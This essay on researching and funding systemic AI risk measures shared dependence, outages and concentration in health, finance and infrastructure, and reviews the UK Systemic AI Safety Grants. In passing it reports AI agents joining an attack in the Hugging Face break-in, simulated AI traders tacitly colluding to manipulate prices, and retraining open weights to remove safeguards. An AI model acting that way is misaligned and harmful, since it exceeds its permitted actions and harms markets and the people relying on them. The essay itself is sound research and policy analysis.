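On the day of the outage, practices that used the model did 12 percentage points worse than the other practices. That gap understates the outage's effect, because the model's users normally do better. Their share fell by 20 points, while the other practices' share fell by 2, perhaps because it was a busy day, so the best estimate of the effect is 18 points. This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the outage.

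If practices are of equal size and 30 per cent of them use the model, the region still answers about 78 per cent of urgent messages in time. That share drops below 75 per cent once adoption passes about 58 per cent. Adoption alone doesn't measure harm, but here it shows how close the region is to failing its patients. The estimate is probably optimistic, since wider adoption leaves fewer practices able to help the rest. If the share of messages answered in time fell by only a point or two more at practices using the model than at the others, that would count against the concern. If practices that had used the model for five years coped as well as recent adopters, that would count against the more specific worry that staff forget how to sort messages themselves.

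Law needs its own question because courts would fail differently. To study wrong outputs, a researcher could check every citation in a random sample of closed cases and measure how often judges relied on precedents that don't exist. Courts that check citations automatically could serve as the comparison. Counting only the cases reported in newspapers would take much less work, but it would miss the errors nobody caught, which matter most here.

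### What financial authorities have counted

Finance is probably the sector where authorities have tried hardest to collect such data. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI makes firms trade alike. Direct measures of that risk, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, were not available.

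The UK has some of the best public data on AI use in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms used AI. The next edition, in October 2026, asked about AI agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of firms had deployed agents but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and that fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. For a research question about AI-driven market crashes, the share of firms that give agents a high degree of autonomy is much more informative than the share that have deployed them.

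Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third-party AI accounted for 53 per cent of the systems that matter most to firms in 2026. Comparing these figures can't show whether the share rose, because the 2024 figure covers every use of AI and the 2026 figure covers only the important ones. An indicator has to keep the same denominator to show a trend.

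Firms also can't report dependencies they don't know about. According to 凤凰网, about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey, and only 24 per cent said they had a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, while 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A bank may know the name of its fraud-screening product without knowing which model the product runs on. The FSB found that banks also differ in how they label a model they have bought and modified, with some calling it "third-party" and others "internally developed".

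Suppliers know which model each product runs on, so researchers will not get the missing deployment data by sending banks longer questionnaires. But authorities' surveys generally don't include suppliers, and many suppliers are outside financial regulation. The FSB suggests registers of critical AI services, notifications when a supplier has an incident, and more sharing of data between authorities. It also suggests shorter surveys, and one authority credited its very high response rate to simple questions. A research team could ask banks only which products they use for which critical tasks, then ask the few suppliers which models those products run on.

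Regulators have been slow to measure dependence on third-party AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that only 18 per cent of the regulators it surveyed collected data on it, and that nearly half had no plans to start within two years. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2026 that a consortium it had set up with the Financial Conduct Authority was studying concentration among model providers.

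### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Suppose three companies supply all the fraud-screening products in a country, and their products screen 60, 25 and 15 per cent of payments. The index is:

60² + 25² + 15² = 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index approaches zero when there are very many small suppliers and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, in this case about 2.2.

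Now suppose the two largest products run on the same underlying model. Counted by model, the shares are 85 and 15:

85² + 15² = 7,225 + 225 = 7,450

That is equivalent to about 1.3 equal suppliers. No bank has changed its supplier, so sales figures would look normal. The index rises by twice the product of the two shares (2 × 60 × 25 = 3,000), so a hidden link between large suppliers raises it most. If the 25 and 15 per cent suppliers had shared a model instead, the index would have risen by only 750.

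A researcher should therefore calculate the index for the layer where the fault would occur, using shares by model for a bad model update and shares by cloud provider for a power cut at a data centre. The layers can also connect firms that seem to have little in common. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes research in which the European Central Bank warned that institutions using the same technology could face shared risks, even if they use it for different tasks.

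Published figures are rarely detailed enough to calculate the concentration index. In the 2026 UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. If the other suppliers are all tiny, the index could be anywhere from about 2,080, if the three have equal shares, to about 6,240, if one has nearly all of the 79 per cent. The survey figure also counts relationships of very different sizes, since one may cover a small application and another a bank's whole payment system.

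A different mistake would be to read the Cambridge survey's results as market shares. Of the financial firms that answered, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's, but firms could name several providers and on average named at least 2.6. Converting the mentions into shares would give a concentration index of about 1,700, just below the US threshold. But if firms were of equal size and every OpenAI user relied on OpenAI for 90 per cent of its AI work, the index would be above 4,600. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it counts a model that approves loans and a model that someone tried once as one mention each.

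### Switching suppliers and recovering from an outage

Concentration is less dangerous if customers can easily switch suppliers. The FSB suggests measuring this by the cost and performance of rival services, the number of competitive suppliers, the number of firms using products from a supplier that also owns the underlying infrastructure, and the time and money needed to switch. It found little evidence that authorities were evaluating substitution in depth.

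Cost and performance are the easiest to find, since public leaderboards list them, but they may be the least informative. Two models with similar scores can need different instructions, software connections, contracts and internal approvals. A better measure is the time a bank takes to move one real task to another supplier and get acceptable results. Testing one bank alone may still be misleading, because a supplier with room for one new customer may not have room for forty on the same morning. The evidence on correlated errors also suggests that the new supplier's model may fail on the same cases as the old one. Models that a bank can download and run on its own computers avoid some of these problems, if it has the computers and staff ready.

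Recovery time is the closest of these indicators to actual harm. Researchers should measure it until the service is back to normal, which can be long after the supplier has fixed the fault. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payments an hour and uses a model that can screen 12,000. A six-hour outage leaves a backlog of 60,000. Once the model is running again, the bank can clear only 2,000 of these an hour while keeping up with new payments, so clearing the backlog takes another 30 hours. Customers would experience delays for a day and a half, even though the supplier would record a six-hour outage. If staff could screen half of the payments by hand during the outage, the backlog and the time needed to clear it would both halve.

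In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a risk. This category includes "collective forgetting", in which an organisation loses the ability to carry out a process by hand. The survey measured firms' concern, so whether their staff can still do the work by hand remains an open question. A drill in which staff had to work without the model for a morning could test this.

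### What each method can establish

The choice of method depends on which part of the question is still unanswered.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Who depends on which supplier, and for what | Contains no failures |
| Incident investigation | How one failure happened | Can't show how often such failures occur |
| Hazard analysis | Which combinations of faults could stop a service | Omits faults that nobody thought of |
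| Simulation | What would follow if organisations behaved as assumed | The assumptions may be wrong |
| Stress test | Whether organisations could cope with a given shock | Can't show how likely the shock is |
| Field experiment | Whether a change makes a difference in real work | Usually too small to reproduce a sector-wide failure |

The UK surveys provide usage data, which is useful mainly for deciding where to look next. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of incident investigation because it established what the agents knew when they joined the attack, which counting incidents would not have revealed. But one investigation can't show how common such behaviour is, and investigators see only the failures that someone noticed.

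Hazard analysis can start before anything has gone wrong. In a fault tree, analysts start with the event they want to avoid, such as "no payments screened today", and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with one fault and work forwards through the safeguards that might stop it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate of the overall risk.

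The method depends on correct assumptions about what the parts share. Suppose a bank has two fraud-screening products, each down on 1 per cent of days. If they fail independently, both are down on 0.01 per cent of days, or about once in 27 years. If half of each product's outages come from a model they share, both are down on about 0.5 per cent of days, or nearly twice a year. An analyst who didn't know about the shared model would understate the risk of both failing together by a factor of 50.

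AI makes this harder because classical methods assume that analysts can specify in advance how a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation in which analysts work through a model's abilities, knowledge and access to other systems, trace how each could lead to harm, and give the risk as a range with written assumptions. For a sector, analysts would have to examine rotas, contracts and spare capacity as closely as the model.

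Simulation is well suited to questions about how AI systems interact. 凤凰网 describes Wharton School research in which AI programs traded with one another in a simulated market. Although the programs didn't communicate, their repeated responses to one another's trades could gradually produce manipulated prices. The result shows that collusion doesn't require an agreement, but it isn't evidence that collusion is happening in real markets, particularly as firms such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

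Stress tests examine what organisations would do under a specified shock. Congressional staff did a simple version when they calculated how many banks would have failed with Continental Illinois. For AI, a supervisor could tell twelve banks that their model provider will be unavailable for three days and ask each for its plan. Each plan might look sound on its own, even if all twelve banks intended to switch to the same rival, which had room for only four. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that in August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology. A research team could help by collecting the plans and checking whether they are compatible.

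### Separating AI's effect from everything else

If thirty banks sell the same shares on the same morning, they may all be following one model or reacting to the same news. Authorities told the FSB that they struggled to identify which part of such market correlations was due to AI. Researchers usually address this by finding a situation in which the AI changes and everything else stays as constant as possible.

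Chatbot outages can help researchers study how AI use affects a market, because investors don't choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), a working paper cited by the FSB, found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. The outages are not quite an experiment, because a dramatic news day could both overload ChatGPT and increase trading. Researchers therefore have to compare each outage with similar hours on similar days. The result is evidence that some investors use ChatGPT when they trade, but it doesn't show that the market would break down without it. In 2025, the FSB said there was still little empirical evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting market outcomes.

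A planned experiment can remove the problem of timing. A bank could randomly choose branches to work without their AI model on a given morning and compare their delays with those of the other branches. Hospitals couldn't ethically do this with urgent patients, but they could ask nurses to sort a random sample of past cases by hand. Where neither is possible, researchers can use staggered rollouts, like the triage update that reached half the hospitals first, provided the most capable organisations didn't all adopt early.

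Small experiments measure how losing a model affects one branch while the rest of the sector is working, which is a major limitation for studying systemic risk. That branch can send customers to other branches and get help from head office. A researcher would need a stress test or simulation to estimate what happens when the rest of the sector isn't working either.

### Failures too rare to count

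Ten years without a sector-wide failure can rule out only very frequent failures. If the chance of a failure is the same each year and years are independent, such a record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 26 per cent, or about one failure every four years on average.

Pooling countries can lower the limit, but it helps less if their banks all use the same few models, because the countries are then not independent. Twenty independent countries with ten quiet years each would give 200 country-years and lower the limit to about 1.5 per cent. In the extreme case, where one fault would stop all twenty at once, the other nineteen add no information about how often it happens.

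Smaller failures are more promising to study because they are much more common than breakdowns. They include short outages, faulty updates that someone caught in time and days when a fallback barely worked. Researchers can track how far each one went by recording whether the product stopped, whether staff took over, how long the backlog lasted and whether other organisations had to help. The incident notifications that the FSB recommends would supply some of this information if firms also had to report how they recovered.

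Even many short outages may be a poor guide to a long one. Staff who can screen payments by hand for an hour may be exhausted by the second day, and a rival supplier that can lend spare capacity for an afternoon may need it back. A study of two-hour outages can therefore support claims about outages of two hours, or perhaps four. Researchers would need a drill or stress test lasting three days to support a claim about a three-day outage.

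## Choosing remedies to study outside the model

If forty hospitals in a region miss patients because they share a triage model, researchers who blame the model will propose better training data, while those who blame the region's dependence on one product will propose studying purchasing rules, nurses' rotas and ambulance routes. A technical reviewer may object that this is hospital management, and some of it is, such as paying for two triage nurses on each shift. But finding out whether two are enough at a hospital that has relied on the product for three years is research, because nobody knows the answer and it would help hospitals elsewhere.

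The framing also changes the measure of success. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes hazards, which are possible sources of future harm, from harms that have happened, and warns that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm. After Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the response focused on the broken levee and led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system. The essay also attributes the deaths to run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure. A levee that held would still have saved many lives, so the example doesn't count against work on components, but it does suggest judging a remedy for triage failures by how many patients get treatment in time.

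### Adapting to a capability that has already spread

Much of the thinking about such remedies goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist, or who can get them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability once it has spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

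"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, it reaches users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the effects afterwards. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff in order to steal sensitive files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the files (defence), and plant false documents among them so that buyers can't trust what was stolen (remedy).

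Bernardi and colleagues expected adaptation to matter more as training became cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Supervising a growing number of increasingly small developers would be difficult and intrusive. Restricting a model also blocks good uses. For example, preventing it from discussing virology makes it less useful to medical students.

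Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Their examples for elections range from checking that social media accounts belong to humans to rerunning a manipulated vote. They offer these examples for brainstorming and make no claim about their merits, so a funder should treat them as hypotheses to test.

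The scheme fits misuse better than shared dependence. In the triage case, the "harmful use" is ordinary care at hospitals that each had good reason to buy the product. The scheme's definition of adaptation also holds fixed how a capability spreads, so a limit on how many hospitals may rely on one model arguably doesn't count as adaptation. Sorting remedies by which part of the failure they address is more useful for systemic risk.

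### Five kinds of remedy

| What the remedy does | Who can act | What research has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces shared dependence | Hospital purchasing groups, financial supervisors, competition authorities | How many joint failures a second supplier would prevent, and what it would cost in accuracy |
| Stops a failure from spreading | Vendors, cloud companies, operators of platforms that agents use | How long an update should run at a few sites before the rest receive it |
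| Keeps a fallback working | Hospitals, utilities and their inspectors | How long staff can manage without AI, and how fast they lose the skill |
| Detects and reports incidents | Regulators, developers and their customers | Which reports would reveal a shared fault in time to act |
| Speeds recovery | Emergency planners, ministries, insurers | Which services have to return before others can |

Reducing dependence on a single model can make the average year worse. Suppose half of the forty hospitals in the invented region switch to a second model. In an ordinary week it misses 3 per cent of urgent cases, compared with 2 per cent for the first model, but in the week of the new infection it misses only 10 per cent, compared with 40. The number of patients missed in the worst week falls from 1,600 to 1,000, but the total for the year rises from 5,680 to 6,100. A purchaser therefore has to know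 how much more harm it does to miss many patients in one week than to miss the same number over a year. If the second model also misses 40 per cent in the bad week, which is possible given how often different models make the same errors, the worst week's number stays at 1,600 and the year's total rises to 6,700.

Staged updates involve a different trade-off: a trial at more hospitals detects faults more reliably but exposes more patients. Two hospitals that each see 100 urgent patients a week might together expect four missed cases a week, or eight if a faulty update doubled the rate. If the vendor raised the alarm at eight, it would get a false alarm about one week in twenty and still overlook the faulty update about 45 per cent of the time. With ten hospitals and an alarm at 28 missed cases, false alarms would be about as common and the vendor would catch the fault about 98 per cent of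 the time, but the trial would expose five times as many patients. Researchers could look for a better compromise, such as a longer trial at four hospitals.

Fallbacks are hard to test under realistic conditions. The forum post *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* recommends testing them deliberately, because clinicians who no longer practise a task will be slow when the AI goes offline. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add that AI designed for uncertainty it can represent statistically handles cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions poorly. They want to limit the autonomy of AI in critical infrastructure for this reason. Staff are therefore most likely to need the fallback when conditions are unusually bad, so a drill in normal conditions will make it look better than it is.

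More incident reports don't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. If use of AI doubled, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent. Better reporting could also account for some of the rise. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, which makes it easy to overlook. If a hospital reports "delayed treatment" without naming the triage product, nobody can connect its case with one at another hospital. Nagaraj and Lee's result on irreversible harm also implies that even a perfect report comes too late for the first patients.

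One organization's recovery often depends on another's. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Researchers who studied only the airports would have concluded that they were ready. For AI, researchers would have to ask whether a hospital's recovery plan relies on a laboratory whose own plan relies on the same cloud provider.

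### Little evidence on what works

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by when they take effect. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe, absorption keeps essential functions going during it, recovery restores normal service, and adaptation makes society less vulnerable to the next one. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, isolating infected parts of a computer network, restoring systems from offline backups and using insurance to reward safer practice. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. A measure's category also gives little indication of who has to act, since DNA screening and media literacy both count as resistance, but screening involves laboratory suppliers and media literacy involves schools.

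They found little concrete evidence on whether most of these measures work against risks from AI. Some are fairly mature, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Most of their examples come from dealing with other dangers. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures can reduce vulnerability and speed recovery, but it is unclear whether this applies to AI. A measure's effects may also vary from place to place, since a media literacy course that works in one language or community may fail in another.

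Research funders can pay for better evidence, which ministers can't always wait for. This is a reason for funders to favour trials of existing measures over further catalogues of possible ones. In Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation cycle, society identifies the risks, chooses a response, then puts it in place and checks its effect. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle, so a government with a long list of measures but no way to evaluate them isn't very resilient by their definition.

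### What the Singapore Consensus leaves out

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came out of a meeting of scientists, officials and developers in May. It adds societal resilience to the three areas in the 2025 edition: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It added this area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Work on societal resilience includes monitoring how AI spreads and what people use it for, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, such as ways to identify them.

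The Consensus covers technical research and excludes research on AI policy. One plausible argument for this limit is that scientists from competing countries may find it easier to agree on how to trace an agent than on who should regulate it. But the Consensus also says that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient". It says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce them, but that market incentives were too weak to make this happen. It describes standardisation and adoption as the largest barrier for methods of identifying AI-generated content.

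Excluding policy research therefore leaves out the study of why people don't use existing remedies. A programme that copied these priorities could fund a better incident database but not a study of why hospitals fail to report to it. It could fund a tool for switching between models but not a comparison of purchasing rules that would make hospitals buy the tool. The section on agents goes somewhat beyond engineering by proposing market mechanisms and institutions that give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour. Even so, a funder interested in systemic risk should treat the Consensus as a list of technical questions and add its own questions about incentives.

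### AI in critical infrastructure

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a resilience agenda for US critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water, transport and communications. *Load-Bearing* argues that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky had examined dependence on a few cloud companies in *Cloud Reassurance* (2024), and they regard several large cloud outages since then as examples of the risks they foresaw.

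They argue that operators increasingly need AI to manage the power grid, while AI needs data centres, which depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. They add that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse a decision. As a precedent, they cite utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and are still struggling with the many cyber threats that followed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, drew a similar lesson from a 2024 workshop. It distinguished failures of the AI that operators use from attacks in which someone else uses AI against them. Faster patching helps mainly against attacks, whereas a working fallback helps in both cases.

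Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failure at a bank, where a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, with one at a utility, where the power might go out. The comparison understates the danger at banks, since a shared screening model could hold up payments across a country. But they are right that a power cut quickly affects other sectors, including the data centres that run the AI.

As remedies, they propose starting now to apply best practices from earlier introductions of advanced technology into critical systems. They argue, in part, that investment in AI is currently large enough to pay for resilience measures, whereas correcting mistakes after operators have built AI into their systems could be prohibitively expensive. Researchers could test this claim by asking utilities today what it would cost to run without a particular AI tool, then asking again in three years.

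The recommendations are for all branches of the federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, so someone has to coordinate them. S&P Global reports that an executive order of 2 June created a central channel through which operators, the government and frontier AI companies can jointly patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. In November the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration. They include stronger basic cybersecurity and the use of AI to defend industrial control systems.

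It is less clear which agency should lead. ARI (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for designating AI infrastructure as a separate critical sector. The criteria include whether a disruption would be debilitating and whether existing rules adequately manage risks across the sector. But an earlier attempt to designate space systems struggled because every part of government had to accept the same lead agency. Hayden, a vice president at General Dynamics Information Technology, told CyberScoop the effort was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". The director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can already add individual companies to existing sectors, which might achieve some of the same coordination sooner.

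A hypothetical blackout shows how the diagnosis could become a study. A utility needs 12 hours to restore its grid with an AI planning tool and 36 hours without it. The tool runs in a distant data centre, and the utility reaches it through a phone network whose batteries last eight hours. When the batteries run out, the utility has done two-thirds of the work. The rest takes 12 hours by hand, so the blackout lasts 20 hours. Four more hours of battery power would shorten it to 12. If the engineers who knew how to do the work by hand have retired, restoration could stop at two-thirds.

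Each remedy depends on a different body. The phone company controls the batteries, the utility can hold drills, and the vendor might supply a version of the tool that runs in the utility's own control room. State regulators influence whether the utility can recover its costs from customers. A research team could estimate how many hours of blackout each remedy would avoid per dollar, which none of these bodies has much reason to work out for the others. Some of the best remedies may involve no software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on poorly defended services that people's lives depend on, expects effective solutions often to come from outside cybersecurity. A water company, for example, might keep valves that staff can turn by hand.

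### Prevention and resilience

The main argument for prevention is that some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic, can't be undone. Slower harms can also become permanent while a society waits to see whether it can adapt. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a major disruption of the labour market could cause mass discontent and instability that would be harder to deal with than the first job losses.

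The case for resilience is stronger once a capability is out of its developer's control. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and people who download them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Stolen weights would create the same problem, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. They also warn that developers who compare each release only with what is already available may miss how small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 10 per cent, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original.

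The two approaches depend on each other more than this dispute suggests. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. If so, safeguards on a closed model may delay wide access to a dangerous capability by only a few months. Their value then depends on which defences society can prepare in that time. A DNA supplier might be able to update its screening, but a country could hardly build a new vaccine factory. Research on how long each defence takes to prepare would help developers decide how long to hold a model back.

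Work outside the model can also prevent harm. DNA screening, for example, can stop an attacker from obtaining dangerous material, whichever model the attacker used. For irreversible harms, a funder should look first for measures of this kind. They may not be enough, because defence doesn't always have the advantage. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Tools built for defence can also help attackers, since software that finds weaknesses for engineers to fix can find the same weaknesses for thieves. Where attack is much easier than defence and only a few companies have the capability, keeping it from spreading deserves priority. But restricting dangerous capabilities would not prevent a three-day outage of an ordinary hospital product.

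### Who pays for resilience

Critics can object that resilience moves costs from developers to the public. Suppose forty hospitals each spend £400,000 a year on triage nurses in case the shared model fails, or £16 million in total. If the developer spent £5 million on better testing, the hospitals could safely manage with half the nurses and save £8 million. That would save £3 million overall, but the developer would pay for the testing and the hospitals would get the savings, so the testing might never happen. Research showing that hospitals can cope could also give the developer an excuse not to improve the model.

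Bengio and colleagues accept that developers bear only part of the harm their risks could cause, and so have limited incentives to invest in resilience. How much governments should pay for it is unsettled. Donations for research, such as the OpenAI Foundation's pledge to support AI resilience, don't cover the wages of staff such as nurses.

The organisation that does the work need not be the one that pays for it. Only hospitals can keep nurses in practice, but a contract could make the vendor contribute to their wages, or a liability rule could make the developer pay when its model fails. Insurers could charge more for a product that leaves its customers without a fallback. Sharing the work can also make it cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of the fight against child sexual abuse material, where infrastructure shared by several institutions cuts costs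 and makes companies more accountable. According to the essay, firms lack the independence to monitor themselves, which is a reason to involve outsiders even when developers pay.

This answers the objection only where someone can make the developer pay. When a stranger has modified an openly released model, it is unclear who should be held accountable, and a hospital may have little power to bargain with a large foreign supplier. In those cases the public may well pay. A proposal to study fallbacks should therefore include estimates of their effect, their yearly cost, and how much of that cost better testing by the developer would save.

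## Writing a funding call and selecting projects

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants were an early attempt to base an open funding competition on the distinction between model-level and systemic risk. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, published the call, an outline of how it chose the winners, and a list of all 20, so anyone can compare the call with the funded projects.

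### From 300 applications to 20 grants

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, with up to £8.5 million in funding. She argued in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* that the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) now had ways to evaluate models, so the next job was to make AI safe "across the whole of society". AISI wanted to start this work before companies developed and deployed more advanced models.

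The call opened on 15 October, after a change of government. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted to speed up the adoption of AI and presented the grants as a way to build the public trust this would need. Safety research often helps build trust, but it can conflict with the aim of faster adoption. A study that persuaded hospitals to stop buying a popular triage product might prevent a disaster but would slow adoption.

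The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and the government promised the rest for later phases. Teams had 12 months to spend the money, according to AISI's official listing, *Systemic Safety Grants*, and only shortlisted teams had to submit a detailed budget. Each project needed a leader based in the UK, though up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how the field of applicants narrowed.

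| Stage | Who decided | Applications left |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, 26 November 2024 | | More than 300 |
| Sift | More than 150 outside reviewers | 82 |
| Expert panel | Outside experts under Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group | Recommendations to AISI |
| Final selection, announced 3 April 2025 | AISI | 20 |

Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, ran the review. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked for volunteer reviewers from research, industry and charities, gave them a week, and told them to expect about three hours' work. If 150 reviewers split 300 applications and each worked three hours, each application got 90 minutes in total, or half an hour from each of three reviewers.

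In half an hour, a reviewer can spot a weak application but can hardly rank the good ones. If different reviewers' scores for the same application have a standard deviation of one point, the average of three scores has a standard error of about 0.6, and the difference between two applications' averages has a standard error of about 0.8. An application that leads another by half a point may just have had more generous reviewers. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a list of answers for applicants, allowed for "partial randomisation" at this stage. Usually, this means that reviewers pass the clearly good applications, reject the clearly bad ones and choose among the rest by lottery. This suits a new field, because hurried reviewers will probably favour familiar methods. AISI's account of the shortlisting doesn't mention a lottery, so it may not have used one.

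The panel judged merit and potential impact, and AISI then chose projects based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. A funder has good reason to make the final choice with the whole list in view, because a panel that scores applications one at a time can end up with eight projects on misinformation and none on finance. The drawback was that AISI's own expertise lay mostly in testing models. AISI published the winners without the panel's ranking, so outsiders can't tell whether its final choice made the portfolio more or less focused on systemic risk.

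### What the call covered

AISI described systemic safety as the attempt to protect societies and their key infrastructure from risks that arise as people deploy AI. It contrasted this with model safety, which makes the models themselves safer. AISI also defined the field, on its page introducing the programme, in the same broad terms that the 2025 International AI Safety Report used for systemic risks. Applicants could meet either definition without naming a system that might stop working, so a project on almost any social effect of AI could qualify.

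The AI Security Institute defined the exclusion much more sharply, using two example projects on AI-generated misinformation. Training a model to give more accurate answers was out of scope, while building users' trust in legitimate digital content, "even where AI outputs are often unreliable", was in scope. The May announcement had made a similar distinction between action on the platforms that spread fake images, which was in scope, and action on the models that generate them, which was not.

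Both projects in each pair address the same harm, so the examples show that a socially important subject isn't enough to qualify. An applicant also has to show that the project would intervene somewhere other than the model. One test is to imagine that the developer replaces the model next month. Researchers might have to redo a method for making the old model more accurate, but a system that lets readers check where a photograph came from would still be useful.

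The misinformation example does not settle how to treat two common kinds of project: testing a product for weaknesses without trying to retrain it, and building an AI tool to defend a sector. Elsewhere in the call, AISI encouraged the first by suggesting better methods to assure AI tools in finance, and the second by suggesting AI systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Applicants who proposed to work on a model or product could therefore cite AISI's own list.

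That list had ten sector headings, including health, finance, law, transport, emergency services, and food, water and energy. It also had five cross-sector topics, such as insurance against AI risks and ways to identify AI agents. Some of the questions were systemic even on a strict definition, including how AI adoption might make several transport systems fail at once and how the structure of the AI market affects risk. Others, such as whether AI could help retrain workers, were about putting AI to good use. AISI said that it wanted to crowdsource ideas and that the list wasn't exhaustive, which was reasonable for a first round. But the list didn't rank the topics, so nobody could tell whether AISI would prefer a first project on water to a fifth on misinformation.

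AISI's call looked two to five years ahead, and AISI said it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer. It thought that wider uptake, models that act for their users, better audio and video, more personalised models, and more contact between models were plausible in the meantime. Counted from the opening of the call, the period runs from October 2026 to October 2029, so the break-in at Hugging Face happened three months before it began.

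If a call covers only the near future, say three years, reviewers can judge whether a hospital is likely to buy a certain product in that time, and hospital managers may be willing to discuss it. But dates are a weak guide to what a call should leave out when AI moves this fast, because one reviewer may expect a capability in ten years and another in two. It would be safer to state a condition, such as "risks that arise once most general practices let AI sort their messages" or "once agents can place orders without approval". Research on such a condition stays relevant whether the condition is met in 2026 or 2031.

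### What AISI funded

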